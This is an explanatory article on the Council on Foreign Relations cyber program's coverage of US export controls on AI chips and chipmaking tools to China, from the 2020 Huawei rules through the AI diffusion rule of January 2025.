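# The CFR Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program on US Chip Export Controls to China

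## The program and the chip controls before October 2022

The Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program is a research program at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation founded in 1921 that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. The program covers cyber threats, AI governance and the dealings between governments and technology companies. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and the program's writers have followed those rules through several revisions since.

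An export control requires a seller to get government permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on chips. Most of the methods BIS used in 2022 were familiar from earlier disputes over individual Chinese companies, and the program had covered those disputes too.

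### Who writes, and in what form

Adam Segal, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, directs the program. He held the post when CFR launched the program's blog, Net Politics, in October 2014, and CFR still gave him the title on December 2, 2026, in the podcast episode *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Adam Segal* biography, he was a senior advisor in the State Department's cyberspace bureau from April 2023 to June 2024. He worked mainly on an international strategy for cyberspace, not on chips, but he was in the Biden administration when it tightened the chip rules in October 2023, which is relevant to reading his later work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program* page lists three other experts: Jim Baker, Kat Duffy and Tony Oweke.

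The program publishes its writing on chips in a weekly digest and in signed posts. The digest, *Cyber Week in Review*, typically has five one-paragraph items, and chips are one of its many subjects, along with ransomware, TikTok and privacy law. Its writers mostly retell news that others broke and add a sentence or two of background. The digest is therefore good evidence of what an informed observer knew in a given week, but weak evidence that a policy worked. Writers make arguments in the signed posts, which appear on Net Politics. Guests write many of these posts. In October 2020, for example, one guest published a two-part post on Huawei's turn to Russia for talent and technology.

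Segal's name came first in the digest's byline for years. By the end of 2024, the byline listed Duffy and research associates, including Kyle Fendorf. Duffy and Fendorf (2024) announced in the December 20 issue of *Cyber Week in Review* that the digest would pause until early 2025. A year later, that issue was still the newest digest in the blog's listing. The signed pieces therefore matter most for the rules of 2025 and 2026, and some are by CFR fellows outside the program. For example, Michael C. Horowitz, who wrote the Net Politics post on the January 2025 AI diffusion rule, is not on the program's list of experts.

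None of these writers speaks for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which "takes no institutional positions on matters of policy", according to its *Living Our Values* statement. CFR has corporate members, but it accepts no corporate money for research projects and bars those members from influencing the results. Its fellows can disagree in public about chip sales to China, as two later did over the Nvidia H200.

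### Chips, memory and toolmakers

Training a large AI model requires a computer to multiply and add enormous grids of numbers repeatedly. Much of this arithmetic can be done in parallel, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips that carry out thousands of operations at once. Newer manufacturing methods fit more circuitry into each square millimetre. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that this usually saves energy and lowers the cost of training. A developer without the best chips can buy more of the slower ones and pay for the extra electricity and wiring. Denying a country the best chips therefore makes large training runs slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

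Engineers call each generation of chip manufacturing a process node and label it with a number of nanometres, such as 16, 7 or 5. A smaller number means a newer process with denser circuits. The label once matched a physical dimension on the chip, but it is now closer to a model name.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the time a fast processor spends waiting for data, which would otherwise waste much of its speed. It consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, in the same package. The stacks are separate pieces of silicon, and other companies make them, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, so a government can restrict the memory separately from the processor.

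Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, do not own factories to make them. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. For the most advanced chips, they have mostly used Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). China's largest foundry is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

The foundries in turn depend on a few toolmakers. Lithography machines use light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer features. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with ASML in DUV. Other machines deposit thin films, etch them and check the result. Their main makers are Applied Materials,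 Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A production line can't make chips if any step is missing, so the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could hinder a Chinese foundry much more by acting together than Washington could alone.

### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The simplest American export control is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. BIS added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, in May 2019. This left a large gap, because Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed its own chips and TSMC made them in Taiwan, and a chip shipped from Taiwan to China does not appear to be an American export.

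The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei* that the older version applied only to the products of a small set of very tightly controlled technologies, and only when they were shipped to a few countries. BIS rewrote the rule on May 15, 2020, to target Huawei.

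*Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the example of a company outside the United States that makes a Huawei-designed chip in its own foundry. The foundry uses equipment that is essential to making the chip and is either American or built abroad from listed American technology. BIS counts even testing machines as essential. Under the new rule, the chip is subject to US law even though neither the maker nor the buyer is American and the chip never enters the United States. The maker therefore needs a licence to supply it to Huawei. Since hardly any advanced foundry runs without American tools, the rule cut HiSilicon off from nearly every factory able to make its best designs.

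Segal (2022), in *Cyber Week in Review*, wrote that this use of the rule caused Huawei's revenue to fall by nearly 30 percent. Revenue did fall by that much in 2021, but the rule was not the only cause. Huawei had sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, so its revenue no longer included Honor's sales. The sale was itself largely a response to American pressure, so the rule probably still explains much of the drop.

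### The ASML sale, 2018 to 2020

American law was less useful for stopping ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC, a sale the Dutch government had licensed in 2018. Segal (2020), relaying a Reuters story from earlier that week, reported in the January 10, 2020 issue of *Cyber Week in Review* that the Trump administration had campaigned against the sale from 2018 on. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government in person, and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the prime minister. In November 2019 the Dutch authorities delayed the shipment indefinitely.

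Segal wrote that the American efforts "appear to have worked". His caution is fair because the order of events is consistent with that conclusion, but the item contains no Dutch explanation of the decision. He added that no Chinese company could then make the most sophisticated chips. The item is typical of the digest. It consists of a paragraph summarizing other people's reporting and a closing remark that China's drive for its own chip industry had collided with Washington's effort to stop the flow of technology.

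The campaign kept SMIC from getting EUV machines, but SMIC still advanced to a smaller node. On September 1, 2022, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2022) carried the headline that SMIC had created a 7-nanometre chip. A foundry can make such chips with older DUV machines by printing a single layer in several passes, though this takes longer and produces more faulty chips. Banning only the newest machines therefore left China a slower way to make advanced chips, and the debate moved to the older machines.

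### Segal on self-reliance

*China's Move to Greater Self Reliance* (Segal 2021) is Segal's fullest treatment of the Chinese side before the 2022 rules. It was published on December 1, 2021, in *China Leadership Monitor*, a journal with no tie to CFR. Segal asks what Chinese leaders mean when they call for technological independence and how anyone would know whether they had achieved it. He argues that complete self-reliance is unrealistic, that the leadership knows this, and that the goal is "one of degree": to rearrange supply chains on Beijing's terms so that foreign pressure hurts less.

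Segal is pessimistic about China's chances in the near term. The government aimed to make 70 percent of the chips China uses at home by 2025. He puts the actual share at around 20 percent in one place and 16 percent in another, without explaining the difference, but both are far below the target. The industry had enough money, and he cites expected investment of more than $150 billion between 2014 and 2030. But it lacked equipment, mastery of the harder manufacturing processes and skilled workers, of whom it was short some 300,000 by one Chinese estimate.

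Some of the money was lost to fraud. In Wuhan, the promoters of a company called HSMC promised local officials 14-nanometre chips at once and 7-nanometre chips soon after, and the local government invested 15.3 billion renminbi before the scheme was exposed. Huawei, the strongest of the Chinese firms, still could not get the critical chips, even though about 60 percent of the components in its Mate 40E phone were Chinese, more than double the share in the previous model. It fell from first place in world smartphone sales in June 2020 to ninth by October 2021.

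Segal thinks the longer term looks better, mainly because what private companies want has changed. Chinese technology firms used to buy the best parts on the market, which were often American, and they ignored or resisted official pleas to buy Chinese. US controls took that choice away. Segal cites the analyst Dan Wang, who argued that American restrictions had done more than any party directive to push private money into Chinese suppliers. SMIC and the memory maker Yangtze Memory were testing production lines without American technology, though SMIC's was a 40-nanometre line, several generations behind the leading edge. Segal also thinks that waste on the scale of Wuhan is survivable, because the government behaves like a venture capitalist and accepts that many of its bets will fail.

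Segal is less sure of this than he first appears. He calls the longer-term prospects "brighter" midway through the essay, but by the last paragraph he calls them "uncertain at best" and heavily dependent on politics. Much of that politics concerns America's allies. He doubted that Washington could hold a technology coalition together for long, given how much its members trade with China and how far Americans and Europeans differ on privacy and competition law.

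He also describes two Chinese countermeasures from 2021. The first lets Chinese companies sue for losses when someone complies with a foreign restriction that Beijing deems unjustified, and the second allows counter-sanctions. A Korean or European firm facing conflicting American and Chinese rules might remove American technology from its factories altogether. If many did so, the foreign direct product rule would become less effective, since it applies only where American technology is present.

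The essay's weak point is that "a matter of degree" is hard to prove wrong, because Segal doesn't say what share of home-made chips or which process node would count as success. His forecast is still a more useful yardstick than the 70 percent target. Someone who looks only at the target will call the Chinese effort a failure for as long as China imports chips, and may miss the point at which a cut-off stops being a serious threat.

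### The letters of August 2022 and the measure of a chip

The American government had mostly aimed its controls at named companies until August 26, 2022, when it began to target named products. Citing Nvidia's securities filing, the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) reported that officials told the company it immediately needed a licence for any export of its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. AMD reportedly received new licence requirements as well. The order to Nvidia also covered any future chip that matched the A100, according to CSET, so regulators needed a way to determine whether one chip matched another.

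Their measure is total processing performance (TPP). To find it, take the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each value the chip handles. Do this for every bit length the chip supports and keep the highest result. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers:

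- 16-bit: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- 8-bit: 624 × 8 = 4,992

The two results agree because the A100 works twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying speed by length cancels that out. Without the multiplication, a chip would look twice as powerful if its maker quoted the 8-bit speed. The calculation uses speeds for dense matrices, in which the chip processes every entry. Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for matrices in which the chip can skip half the entries because they are zero. Using those speeds by mistake would give 9,984 instead of 4,992. The October 2022 rules set the threshold at 4,800, which the A100 exceeds by 4 percent.

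## The 2022 to 2024 controls, the allies and China's response

Under the rules that BIS issued on October 7, 2022, a seller needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip's TPP, a measure of processing speed, reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so the second condition singled out processors built for that work. The A100 met both conditions. A chip that met only one needed no licence, and a month later Nvidia announced such a chip.

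### Tools and people

The same rules restricted chipmaking tools. American suppliers now needed a licence to equip any factory in China that made processors at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers of storage cells. Earlier controls were mostly meant to keep China from advancing. *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), noted that the new ones were also meant to degrade what Chinese factories could already do. SMIC was already making 14-nanometre chips and Yangtze Memory (YMTC) 128-layer flash.

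BIS also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping such a factory develop or make chips, even if no American product was involved. An American engineer employed by a Dutch toolmaker, for example, could no longer service a machine there without a licence. One official at a Chinese state-owned company called this "a bigger bombshell than stopping us from buying equipment".

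That remark comes from *Washington Raises Stakes in War on Chinese Technology*, an early assessment in *Foreign Policy* by Edward Alden (2022), a CFR fellow outside the program. Alden argued that Washington now cared more about weakening China than about working with it. He pointed to a speech the month before in which Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, dropped the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead in favor of "as large of a lead as possible".

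Alden was less sure that the controls would work, and compared them with the Cold War embargo on the Soviet Union. Goods leaked through smuggling, espionage and third countries, and the Soviets still built advanced weapons, but their technology fell further behind the West's. He concluded that the embargo had probably succeeded. This may give the embargo too much credit, since central planning would also have held Soviet industry back. He expected today's more integrated supply chains to give Washington more power to do harm than it had during the Cold War.

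### What the digests forecast

The program first covered the rules in the October 7 issue of *Cyber Week in Review*, before BIS had published them. Segal wrote that the rules were expected and were meant to slow China's work on nuclear, hypersonic and other advanced weapons. He cited Huawei's loss of revenue after the 2020 rule to give a sense of scale. The comparison is loose, because the 2020 rule cut a single company off from its foundries, while the 2022 rules left Chinese companies free to buy any chip below the threshold.

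A week later, Segal reported that the American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA had suspended their work with YMTC and that ASML had told its US employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the order. These moves showed how quickly the limits on people took effect. In the same item, he wrote that YMTC would probably have to stop making its most advanced chips and cited unnamed experts who predicted that the restrictions would halve SMIC's growth in 2023.

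The controls hurt YMTC, but in 2023 it was still selling flash memory with 232 layers, far above the 128-layer threshold.

SMIC did worse than the experts expected, but the controls may not have been the main reason. Half of its 2022 revenue growth of about 34 percent would have been about 17 percent, but revenue fell by 13 percent in 2023, to $6.3 billion. That was a bad year for chipmakers everywhere. TSMC's revenue fell by about 9 percent in dollars, and revenue at United Microelectronics, a Taiwanese foundry whose product mix is closer to SMIC's, fell by about 20 percent. China's chip output fell by 17 percent in the first two months of 2023, according to China-US Focus, and imports fell even faster. SMIC's revenue then rose by 27 percent in 2024, under tighter controls.

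SMIC also spent about $7.5 billion on equipment and buildings in 2023, more than its revenue. In *Running on Ice*, the research firm Rhodium Group called the controls a powerful brake on leading-edge chips but found that China was adding a great deal of capacity in older processes, which make chips for cars, appliances and medical devices. Foreign toolmakers could still sell most of what those factories needed, which helps explain how SMIC could spend so much.

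The October 14 item also reported that Samsung, Nvidia, TSMC and others had waivers to keep manufacturing in China until September 2023. Nvidia has no factories, so its permission mainly let it keep filling orders through Hong Kong. The waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix lasted much longer than the digest suggested. The US government made them open-ended in October 2023 and did not replace them with yearly approvals until the end of 2025.

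In December 2022 the United States went further against YMTC by adding it and 35 other organisations to the Entity List. Segal reported that 21 of the others were involved in making AI chips, and called the move an escalation.

### The allies and the older lithography machines

The October rules had a gap that the United States could not close alone. If American companies stopped selling etching machines to a Chinese factory, Tokyo Electron could sell it Japanese ones. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called the controls a risky gamble because no other country had joined them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for coordinating controls on goods with military uses, was little help because it works by consensus and its roughly 40 members include Russia. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) judged existing arrangements of this kind too slow and inflexible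 for controls aimed at China, so the American strategy depended on what each ally could do under its own law.

The Biden administration negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments. According to van Gerven (2023), in *US-Dutch ‘deal’ on export controls reeks of coercion*, it had first tried to persuade the Dutch through a joint EU-US council, but the EU had no say in the matter. Van Gerven objected to the word "deal" because the United States had maintained the threat of unilateral measures during the talks. The foreign direct product rule made that threat credible, since ASML's machines contain American parts.

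The December 16, 2022 digest covered the talks while they were under way. Segal wrote that Japan would probably align with the American rules within a month and that the Netherlands would follow. He concluded that toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron could then sell nothing more to Chinese firms. He was much closer to the truth in the next sentence, where he said that the details of Japan's policy were still unclear and that the American limits concerned production below 14 nanometres.

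ASML and Tokyo Electron both sold more to China than before. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024. Tokyo Electron got more than 40 percent of its revenue from China in the year to March 2024. Across all suppliers, Chinese spending on chipmaking tools rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2024. Some of this was stockpiling ahead of the next restriction, and some came from old orders that ASML could fill when customers elsewhere postponed theirs. Much of it went to factories for older chips. The digest's claim was still wrong, because it was about sales to Chinese firms in general.

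By February 3, 2023, the Dutch had agreed to take part, and Segal warned that the details would take months to work out. He called their participation essential because ASML had a monopoly on EUV machines. But the Dutch government had held back EUV shipments to China since 2019, so an agreement about EUV alone would have changed almost nothing.

The new controls extended to DUV machines, which Chinese factories could still buy and which SMIC had used to reach 7 nanometres. The Dutch government told parliament on March 8 that it would control the most advanced tools. ASML took this to mean the NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV machines, according to the Internet Governance Project's *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows* (2023). Immersion machines put a film of water between lens and wafer to print finer detail. ASML said it expected no material effect on its 2023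 results, Space War reported, and its sales to China proved it right. Japan's agreement mattered more for DUV than for EUV because Nikon also makes immersion machines.

The Dutch rule took effect on September 1, 2023. It left out two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which can also make advanced chips by the slower multi-pass method. That October, the United States restricted shipments of both to advanced Chinese factories, and in September 2024 the Dutch took over the licensing. They added some measuring and inspection equipment to their controls in April 2025. Japan's rules took effect on July 23, 2023 and cover 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and other steps. Neither country's rules name China. Both require licences for a wide range of destinations, and Japan has easier terms for 42 countries, a group that excludes China.

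CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* cited a description of the allied response as "piecemeal", and the differences between the three systems kept causing disputes. A US House committee found in October 2025 that the five largest toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, and asked for much wider allied bans. Pressure on the Dutch over DUV sales continued in 2026, when members of Congress wanted to stop immersion machines from going to any factory in China.

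### The A800, the H800 and the rules of October 2023

Nvidia responded to the 2022 chip limits by cutting the speed of the A100's links to other chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the result in China as the A800. The processor could do as much arithmetic as before, so its TPP was still 4,992. Nvidia then did the same to the newer H100 and called it the H800, which was still legal even though its TPP was more than three times the threshold. Slower links waste some time when many chips share a job, but engineers can arrange the work to reduce the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

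BIS closed this route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which it announced on October 17. The new rules dropped the condition on the speed of links between chips, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800.

The rules also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The density threshold covers the two Nvidia chips, as Export Compliance Daily reported officials saying it would, but they would have needed a licence without it. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* described a different workaround for which the density test mattered more, buying a larger number of smaller chips that together match a restricted one. Suppose a designer splits a processor with a TPP of 6,000 into three chips of 2,000 each, all well under 4,800. If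 each measures 300 square millimetres, its density is 2,000 ÷ 300, or about 6.7, and BIS required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For chips in a middle band below that, a seller had to notify BIS first, and BIS could still refuse.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 rules | Licence for China, 2023 rules |
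|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The program covered this update in its digest on November 17, 2023, the day the rules took effect. Segal was at the State Department by then. Duffy's issue said that Nvidia had developed the A800 and H800 "to get around" the first rules, and that three more chips for China were already in testing a month after the update was announced. It did not assess whether BIS could keep up with chips designed around its rules.

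The most powerful of the three was the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit closely within the rule. The middle band began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more, and the H20 was just under the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds. It had far less computing power than the H800, but it kept fast links and could read its memory faster than the H100 could. Fast memory helps when a model is answering users, because it often spends more time fetching data than calculating. Chinese buyers had also used the year between the two rules to stock up on A800s and H800s, according to a letter in The Wall Street Journal (2025).

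### Memory and 140 more companies

The third round came on December 2, 2024, and its main new target was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A Chinese company that could get a processor made at SMIC still needed HBM, which Chinese memory makers were not yet producing in volume. BIS required a licence for any HBM stack with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A common type, HBM3, moves 819 gigabytes a second from a stack of about 120 square millimetres, a density of nearly 7. The limit therefore covered every kind of HBM then in production. It did not cover stacks already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

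BIS also added 24 types of tool, three types of software and 140 companies to its controls. Two new foreign direct product rules extended the controls to certain equipment made abroad, but BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. tightens curbs on China’s access to AI memory, chip tools*, noted that earlier proposals would have restricted more of China's key firms. BIS did not list ChangXin Memory, the Chinese company best placed to make HBM.

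The program marked this update with a guest post, Tobias Feakin's *Silicon Showdown* (2024). Feakin was Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs until 2023 and had watched from an allied government as the American policy took shape. He judged that the policy had achieved "remarkable results" in three years. In his view, chip production was spreading to new places, China's ambitions had suffered real setbacks, and China would probably stay five to ten years behind in cutting-edge manufacturing. He also warned that the pressure could speed up Chinese innovation.

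Some of his evidence doesn't support that verdict. He wrote that China made only 16 percent of the chips it needed, but Segal had used the same figure in 2021, before the controls existed, so it can't measure their effect. His better example is YMTC, which laid off a tenth of its staff after the restrictions led Apple to drop it as a supplier. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* later treated the warning as fact, saying the controls had "clearly accelerated" China's push for self-reliance while making limited progress in constraining Chinese AI.

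### Beijing's countermeasures

China did little in the first weeks after the October 2022 controls beyond denouncing them. The Communist Party was about to hold its congress, and CSIS thought the government had few near-term options.

China's first formal step was a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December. Segal reported the complaint and cited unnamed experts who thought the United States could justify the controls on national security grounds. But that defence was not certain to succeed, because WTO panels had rejected it only days earlier in cases about US steel and aluminium tariffs. The complaint also had little force because the WTO's appeals body had lacked judges since 2019, so a losing government could appeal and leave the case unresolved. China's complaint did not lead to a ruling.

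The same digest said that Beijing was expected to announce a $143 billion package for its chip industry. No single programme of that size followed. The nearest equivalent was the third round of the national chip investment fund in May 2024, with capital of 344 billion renminbi, or about $47.5 billion. China also provided local subsidies and tax breaks, so total support may have been much larger.

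Segal reported on April 7, 2023, that the Cyberspace Administration of China had opened a security review of products from the American company Micron. He wrote that China officially described the review as normal regulation, while some industry analysts saw it as a message to Washington. On May 21 the regulator said it had found "relatively serious" risks, as Fortune (2023) reported, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron. The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). The Chinese regulator published no technical findings, which makes the analysts' reading more plausible. Micron was also a convenient target because Chinese buyers could buy from Samsung and SK Hynix instead. TIME put Micron's annual sales in China at $3.3 billion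 and noted that the ban did not cover the whole market.

China's next measure came on July 3, 2023, when the commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would need licences from August 1. China produced 98 percent of the world's raw gallium and 67 percent of its raw germanium, according to US Geological Survey figures in CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* (2023). Beijing cited national security and did not mention the chip rules. CSIS's *Understanding China's Gallium Sanctions* called the threat weaker than it looked, because Japan, Germany and Australia had their own capacity or could build it.

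Beijing responded more directly to the December 2024 rules. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of "maliciously suppressing China's technology progress" (WorldECR 2024). On December 3, one day after BIS issued them, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

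## The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 and access through the cloud

By the end of 2024, Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but some got them through smugglers in third countries and others rented time on chips that stayed abroad. The Biden administration tried to address both on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office, by issuing the AI diffusion rule, which set licensing terms for AI chips worldwide and for some AI models. The rule took effect that day, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it (BIS, 2025), so the Trump administration would decide whether to enforce it.

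The program published CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025), by University of Pennsylvania political scientist Michael C. Horowitz, on Net Politics the same afternoon. Horowitz mostly explained the rule and did not say whether he thought it wise. The post ends with a note that it does not represent the views of the Department of Defense. Horowitz gave no reason for the note, but former Pentagon officials often add one, and he was a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, according to WestExec's *Michael Horowitz* page. Like Segal, he had worked for the administration whose chip policy he was describing.

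### Three groups of countries

The rule put 18 close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Britain, in a favoured group with almost no limits. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect a refusal. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and Yemen, were in a middle group.

Horowitz wrote that the policy was meant to help American companies export as well as to keep chips from China. The rule did ease exports to some places. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia already needed a licence for any advanced chip, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted that the rule gave them ways to buy some chips without a licence. But it clearly tightened controls on Malaysia and many other countries that had faced no restrictions before.

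Horowitz gave the limits in Nvidia H100s, but the rule sets them in total processing performance (TPP). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put the quota for each middle-group country at 790,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the quota is roughly 49,900 chips.

| Chips going to a middle-group country | Limit in H100s | Period |
|---|---|---|
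| Small orders by one company, no licence needed | About 1,700 | Each year |
| Licensed imports into one country | About 50,000, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington | 2025 to 2027 in total |
| One "national validated end user" in one country | About 100,000, then 270,000, then 320,000 | By the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027 |
| One "universal validated end user" | No fixed number, but at most 7 percent of its chips in any one country | Ongoing |

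The post gives the correct sizes but is imprecise about whom they apply to. Horowitz wrote that each country could import 1,700 chips outside its quota. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the allowance as applying to each company, every year, and warns that a buyer could set up several shell companies to get more chips. Thirty shell companies could have bought 51,000 chips in a year, more than a country's entire quota.

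Horowitz also wrote that a country without national validated status could import only 50,000 chips. But companies held this status, not countries, and BIS stated in guidance that their allocations were separate from the country's. Each company could eventually have put 320,000 chips in one country, so two could have put 640,000 there on top of its quota. Horowitz wrote that companies had two years to reach the 320,000 limit, but the schedule CSIS described ran to the end of 2027, almost three years.

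### Where a validated company could build

Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply to become universal validated end users. They had to meet 19 requirements, by CSIS's count, including staff vetting, transport security and the protection of AI models. Approved companies could build in the middle group without a licence for each shipment. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and close allies combined.

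Suppose such a company owns one million identical chips. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries combined. It may put the other 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. Three countries could hold only 210,000, so it would need at least four to place all 250,000.

Because these limits were percentages, they allowed smaller companies fewer chips. A company with 200,000 chips worldwide could place only 14,000 in Malaysia, however good its security was. The Carnegie Endowment recommended dropping the 7 percent limit because it thought the limit added little protection beyond the security rules and the 25 percent ceiling on the middle group as a whole.

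The country quota also covered fewer chips as chips got faster. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,200 GB300s, and described this as a shrinking cap. The total computing power stayed the same, but frontier developers were building ever larger clusters, so a country held to a fixed quota would fall further behind them. Some lag was intended. Horowitz wrote that the limits were set so that a buyer could train a model about twelve months, or one generation, behind the best.

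### Licences for models

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training, so a Chinese laboratory that stole them could use a model it lacked the chips to train. Exporters needed a licence for the weights of a closed model, one whose weights are not published, if training it had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

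An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months, while 1,700 would need almost five years. The small-order allowance therefore kept a single buyer far from the threshold, but a buyer could have reached it within months if it could get licences for most of a country's quota and put the chips in one place.

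The rule exempted open models. Horowitz explained that the threshold would rise as open models improved, since there was little point in controlling a closed model if anyone could download an open one as good. CSIS saw a drawback in the exemption, because a middle-group country that trained a model on American chips could escape the controls on the model's weights by publishing them. This gave such countries a reason to favour open models, to which China was already the most prolific contributor.

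### The dispute over the tiers

The main critic of the rule cited in the post is Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the software and cloud company Oracle. He argued that the quotas were so low that Huawei, with Chinese subsidies, could take over the market in much of the middle group, as it had done with 5G telecoms equipment. Horowitz also gave the opposing view that Huawei had struggled to make powerful AI chips in quantity. CSIS agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, and put it one to two generations behind. But Huawei took years to win the 5G market, so a shortage of its AI chips in 2025 only partly answers Glueck's argument.

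Oracle also had a lot to lose. CSIS expected the company's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to put it over the 7 percent limit.

Glueck also complained that validation involved too much paperwork and reporting. Horowitz contrasted this with the view of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who believed that his company could meet the security standards. Smith's view is evidence that a very large company could comply, but little evidence that smaller ones could. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the timing, during a presidential transition, and to what it considered too little consultation. Horowitz replied that officials had already consulted industry and that companies had 120 days to comment.

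A few days before the rule was due to take effect, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, made the best case for keeping some kind of tiers. The United States had put controls on the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, partly to stop diversion to China, and smuggling had then grown in Southeast Asia. If Washington added controls there, Carnegie expected smuggling to move again, perhaps to India or Latin America. A standing system for the whole middle group would avoid the need to keep adding controls region by region. It would also spare officials from negotiating dozens of separate deals, when a single one between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had taken months.

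CSIS made the strongest case against the limits on middle-group countries. It accepted that few of these countries were likely to build leading AI models, but argued that forbidding a country to try is very different from expecting it to fail. Governments that had gone along with controls on China might now fear the same treatment and build systems that depended less on Washington. Poland and the Baltic states had particular reason to feel slighted because they had firmly backed American security policy. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET analyst, told GZERO Media (2025) that the rule might make smuggling harder, but that the damage to relations with allies outside the favoured group perhaps outweighed that benefit.

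Carnegie's proposed changes would have dealt with part of this. It wanted to admit Poland, Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU to the favoured group and to tell other countries that they could move up. It also wanted to cut the small-order allowance to about 300 chips, to make shell companies less useful. Countries would still have depended on American goodwill, and CSIS predicted that they would try to escape that dependence, though it had little evidence of this yet.

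### Renting chips abroad

When a Chinese company rents chips, it sends its data and code to a data centre in another country and gets the results back over the network, so no chip enters China. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company, even one outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not freely buy the chips, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to the subsidiary.

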